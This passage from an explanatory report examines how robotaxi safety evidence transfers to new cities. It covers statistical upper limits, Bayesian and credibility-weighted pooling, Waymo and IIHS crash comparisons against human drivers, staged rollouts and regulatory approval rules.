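That comparison is a little unfair because it sets a best estimate against an upper limit. The 95% upper limit for the pooled record is 0.063 per million miles, so the two upper limits differ by a factor of about 24, which is still very large. If this car's serious crash rate in the new city were ten times the pooled rate, the fleet would still have a 67% chance of driving 2 million miles there without a serious crash, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the pooled rate applies.

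To bring the upper limit for the new city down to 0.21 per million miles, roughly the human rate in Waymo's comparison, the company would need to drive more than 14 million miles there without a serious crash. To make a safety claim sooner, it has to use evidence from the older cities and show that they are similar to the new one in ways that affect crashes.

It helps to split the crash rate into two parts:

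crashes per mile = Σ (encounters of type i per mile) × (chance that one leads to a crash)

If the new city has three times as many left turns across traffic but they are otherwise the same, the company can multiply that part of the old rate by three. Local traffic counts would supply the multiplier. If the new city has trams and the old ones had none, the company has no old figure to multiply. The calculation also assumes that each situation is as risky as before, which is doubtful if drivers in the new city cut in more closely or the car has trouble recognising local vehicles.

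More frequent events can help check whether to pool data from the old and new cities. If the fleet brakes hard 50 times per million miles in its old cities, it should do so about 100 times in 2 million miles in the new one. A count of 300 would be a clear sign not to pool. A count near 100 would be weaker evidence in favor of pooling, because some dangerous failures, such as driving smoothly into a closed lane, cause no hard braking.

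### Letting old miles count for something

Bayesian methods let an assessor use the old driving record without treating it as if it came from the new city. The assessor states how confident they are that the new city is no worse than the old one, then calculates how much new driving is still needed.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. To become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs it to drive 69 million miles in City A without a death. The mileage needed in City B depends heavily on how similar the assessor thinks the two cities are.

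| Confidence that City B is no worse than City A | Death-free miles still needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is much higher than the 69 million City A needed because the method assumes the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. With 80% confidence, that leaves three possibilities. The formula weights each one by its starting probability multiplied by the chance of seeing the record so far if that possibility were true.

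| Possibility | At the start | After 69 million miles in A | After 170 million more in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is safe in both cities | 0.70 | 0.695 | 0.682 |
| It is too dangerous in both | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| It is safe in A and too dangerous in B | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.031 |
| Resulting confidence in B | 70% | 74% | about 95% |

Driving in City A halves the second weight but doesn't change the third, because a car that is safe only in City A would have produced the same record there. Only driving in City B can reduce the third weight. An assessor with an independent reason to be 90% confident about City B from the start could ignore City A and would need 69 million miles. But most reasons for confidence in a car come from places where people have already tested it.

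The method makes its uncertainty explicit, but its result depends on a confidence level that somebody has to choose. Lowering that level from 99% to 80% multiplies the required driving by nine, and I doubt anyone could justify choosing one figure over the other for Phoenix and London.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) try to base that number on data. Their invented example moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Inferring 90% confidence from those two percentages is still a judgement. The example also moves to easier conditions, whereas a company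 entering a new city often has no reason to think it will be easier than the old ones.

#### Partial pooling

Insurers have a similar problem when they set a price for a city with few claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts their usual solution to Waymo's reported crashes, most of them minor, from June 2025 to April 2026. Each city's estimate is a weighted average:

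estimate = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average for all cities)

Z, the weight given to a city's own crash rate, rises with the amount of local driving. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, and the four cities together had 5.59. Z for Phoenix was 0.455, so its estimated rate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37 crashes per million miles.

Jang then left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A single pooled rate gave by far the worst predictions, which is evidence against simply combining the cities' data. Jang also tried borrowing more from cities with similar streets, traffic and crash histories. This did no better than ordinary partial pooling, and a simulation suggested that it would take about twelve cities to show an advantage reliably.

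Readers should treat the forecasts for new cities with caution. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.68 and 1.18 crashes per million miles, well below the lowest observed rate in any of the four cities with data. The forecasts seem to leave out the effect of the software version that most of the cars were using. Boston's 95% range, from 0.14 to 8.28, better reflects how little we can infer about its crash rate from the other cities.

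### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's published comparison of its vehicles with human drivers is the largest body of evidence on a deployed system. The latest version covers surface streets in five areas through June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Any injury: Waymo | Any injury: humans | Serious injury or death: Waymo | Serious injury or death: humans |
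|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 48% fewer rear-end crashes with an injury.

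Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, which gives some support for pooling the data from these five. But all five are American cities with little snow, where traffic keeps right, so they aren't a test of how safe Waymo would be in London.

Waymo's record in Atlanta is too short to show that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It had none in 8.6 million miles, but by the rule of three the upper limit on its rate is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The evidence on injury crashes of any severity is much stronger, because Waymo had about seven and human drivers would have had about 55 over the same distance.

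#### The human benchmark

The human rates come from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on similar types of road. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust the rate for serious injuries in this way.

It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive:

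benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i)

Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark adjusted for that mix is 4.8. A fleet with 2.4 crashes per million miles then has a crash rate 50% below the adjusted benchmark, but only 14% below the unadjusted average. The adjustment is fair, but much of a reported improvement can depend on it. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

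The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is suitable for testing whether replacing today's drivers reduces crashes. But a car that beats it doesn't necessarily drive as well as an attentive person. Older cars don't explain the gap. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

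#### An independent check

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' research institute IIHS, found a smaller but still large benefit. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

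There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% in Waymo's comparison, but the two figures don't contradict each other because Waymo's counts only injury crashes and covers a later period.

IIHS is more critical of the federal reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report. That shows which types of crash are relatively common, but not whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

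### How a good average can hide a hazard

A car can have a very low crash rate and still handle one situation badly. Suppose a fleet meets a certain hazard once in 10 million miles, and each encounter has a 5% chance of causing a serious crash. In 271 million miles, the fleet would meet the hazard about 27 times and have one or two serious crashes on average, with a 25% chance of having none. The hazard would add only 0.005 serious crashes per million miles, compared with a total of 0.21 for human drivers.

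Waymo's known failures fit this pattern. Its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, but such failures don't appear in a crash rate if nobody is hit. Even a crash in a closed freeway lane would be missing from the comparison, because it covers only surface streets.

An average per mile also hides how risk differs between people on the road. The risk to a road worker behind a row of cones depends on how the fleet behaves in closed lanes, and its excellent record at intersections does little to reduce that risk. The safety case therefore needs both the overall rate and a separate claim, with its own evidence, for each serious hazard.

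### Entering a city in stages

Waymo argues that good results after release build confidence that its process will produce similar results in new areas. This moves the argument from the similarity of cities to the reliability of the process. It is a reasonable argument, but five areas is a small sample. If each new city had a 45% chance of going badly, there would still be a 5% chance of five successes in a row. (That treats the cities as independent trials, which is crude.)

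Companies therefore enter a city in steps. Typically, the cars first drive with a specialist on board, then without one, then carry a limited group of passengers, and finally carry anyone who downloads the app. In summer 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and it opened its Dallas service to everyone in August. Waymo then expands its service areas, and in late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five cities.

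Staging limits the harm while evidence accumulates, but it can't prove that serious crashes are rare before the public service starts. Even a million driverless miles without a serious crash supports only an upper limit of three per million. If the true rate in a new city were one serious crash per million miles, 100 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have one about every 100 days, and 1,000 cars would have one about every ten days, so a smaller fleet gives the company more time to notice the problem.

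The stages help only if the early driving resembles what follows. A company that starts on quiet streets in summer hasn't tested the city centre in winter. Each extension of hours, area or road type is a small distribution shift, so the company must show each time why the earlier evidence still applies.

### What regulators ask for

Approval rules differ in whether anyone checks that argument before a service expands.

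| Authority | Before expansion | Main basis for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| California | State approval of the wider operational design domain | Test results, crashes and safety plans |
| NHTSA | No general federal approval | Crash reports and defect investigations |
| United Nations regulation | Approval or certification under national law | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service |
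| European Union | Type approval, plus national permission to operate | Audits and tests |
| Britain | A permit for passenger services, with a fuller scheme to follow | Comparison with careful and competent human drivers |
| China | Permission in stages, usually from a city | Tests and local trial driving |

These rules mainly concern performance and the developer's processes. None sets a minimum share of the operational design domain that the training data must cover.

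California comes closest to checking each expansion. The DMV approved a wider operational design domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The DMV can also withdraw part of a domain, as it did with freeways a year later. In its application rules, the DMV asks where and how far the developer has tested, which is evidence about test coverage.

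Federal law lets American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. During an investigation, it can demand internal records, which could include information about training data. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would require manufacturers of automated trucks to present a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one without automation.

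The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 also rely on a safety case. A developer could include evidence about training data in its safety case, and an assessor could ask for more. National and local authorities still control where driverless cars operate, so the adoption of the rules doesn't permit them on any particular street.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its standard on careful and competent human drivers, and an authorisation must state where and in what circumstances a car may drive itself. The permit scheme for passenger services came first, and the government has been aiming to bring in the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027.

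Under China's 2021 national rules for road trials, before a trial can carry passengers or goods, the car must have driven at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres in the proposed area without a traffic violation or a crash for which it was responsible. This checks basic competence on local streets. By the rule of three, 1,000 kilometres without a crash gives an upper limit of about 4,800 crashes per million miles.

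Even a regulator interested only in performance would benefit from knowing whether the training data includes the roads used for the approval test. If it does, the car may pass partly because it has memorised them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains a broader rule of this kind. It requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use them. But the rule does not apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval law. The European Commission only has to take it into account when writing new technical requirements for automated vehicles.
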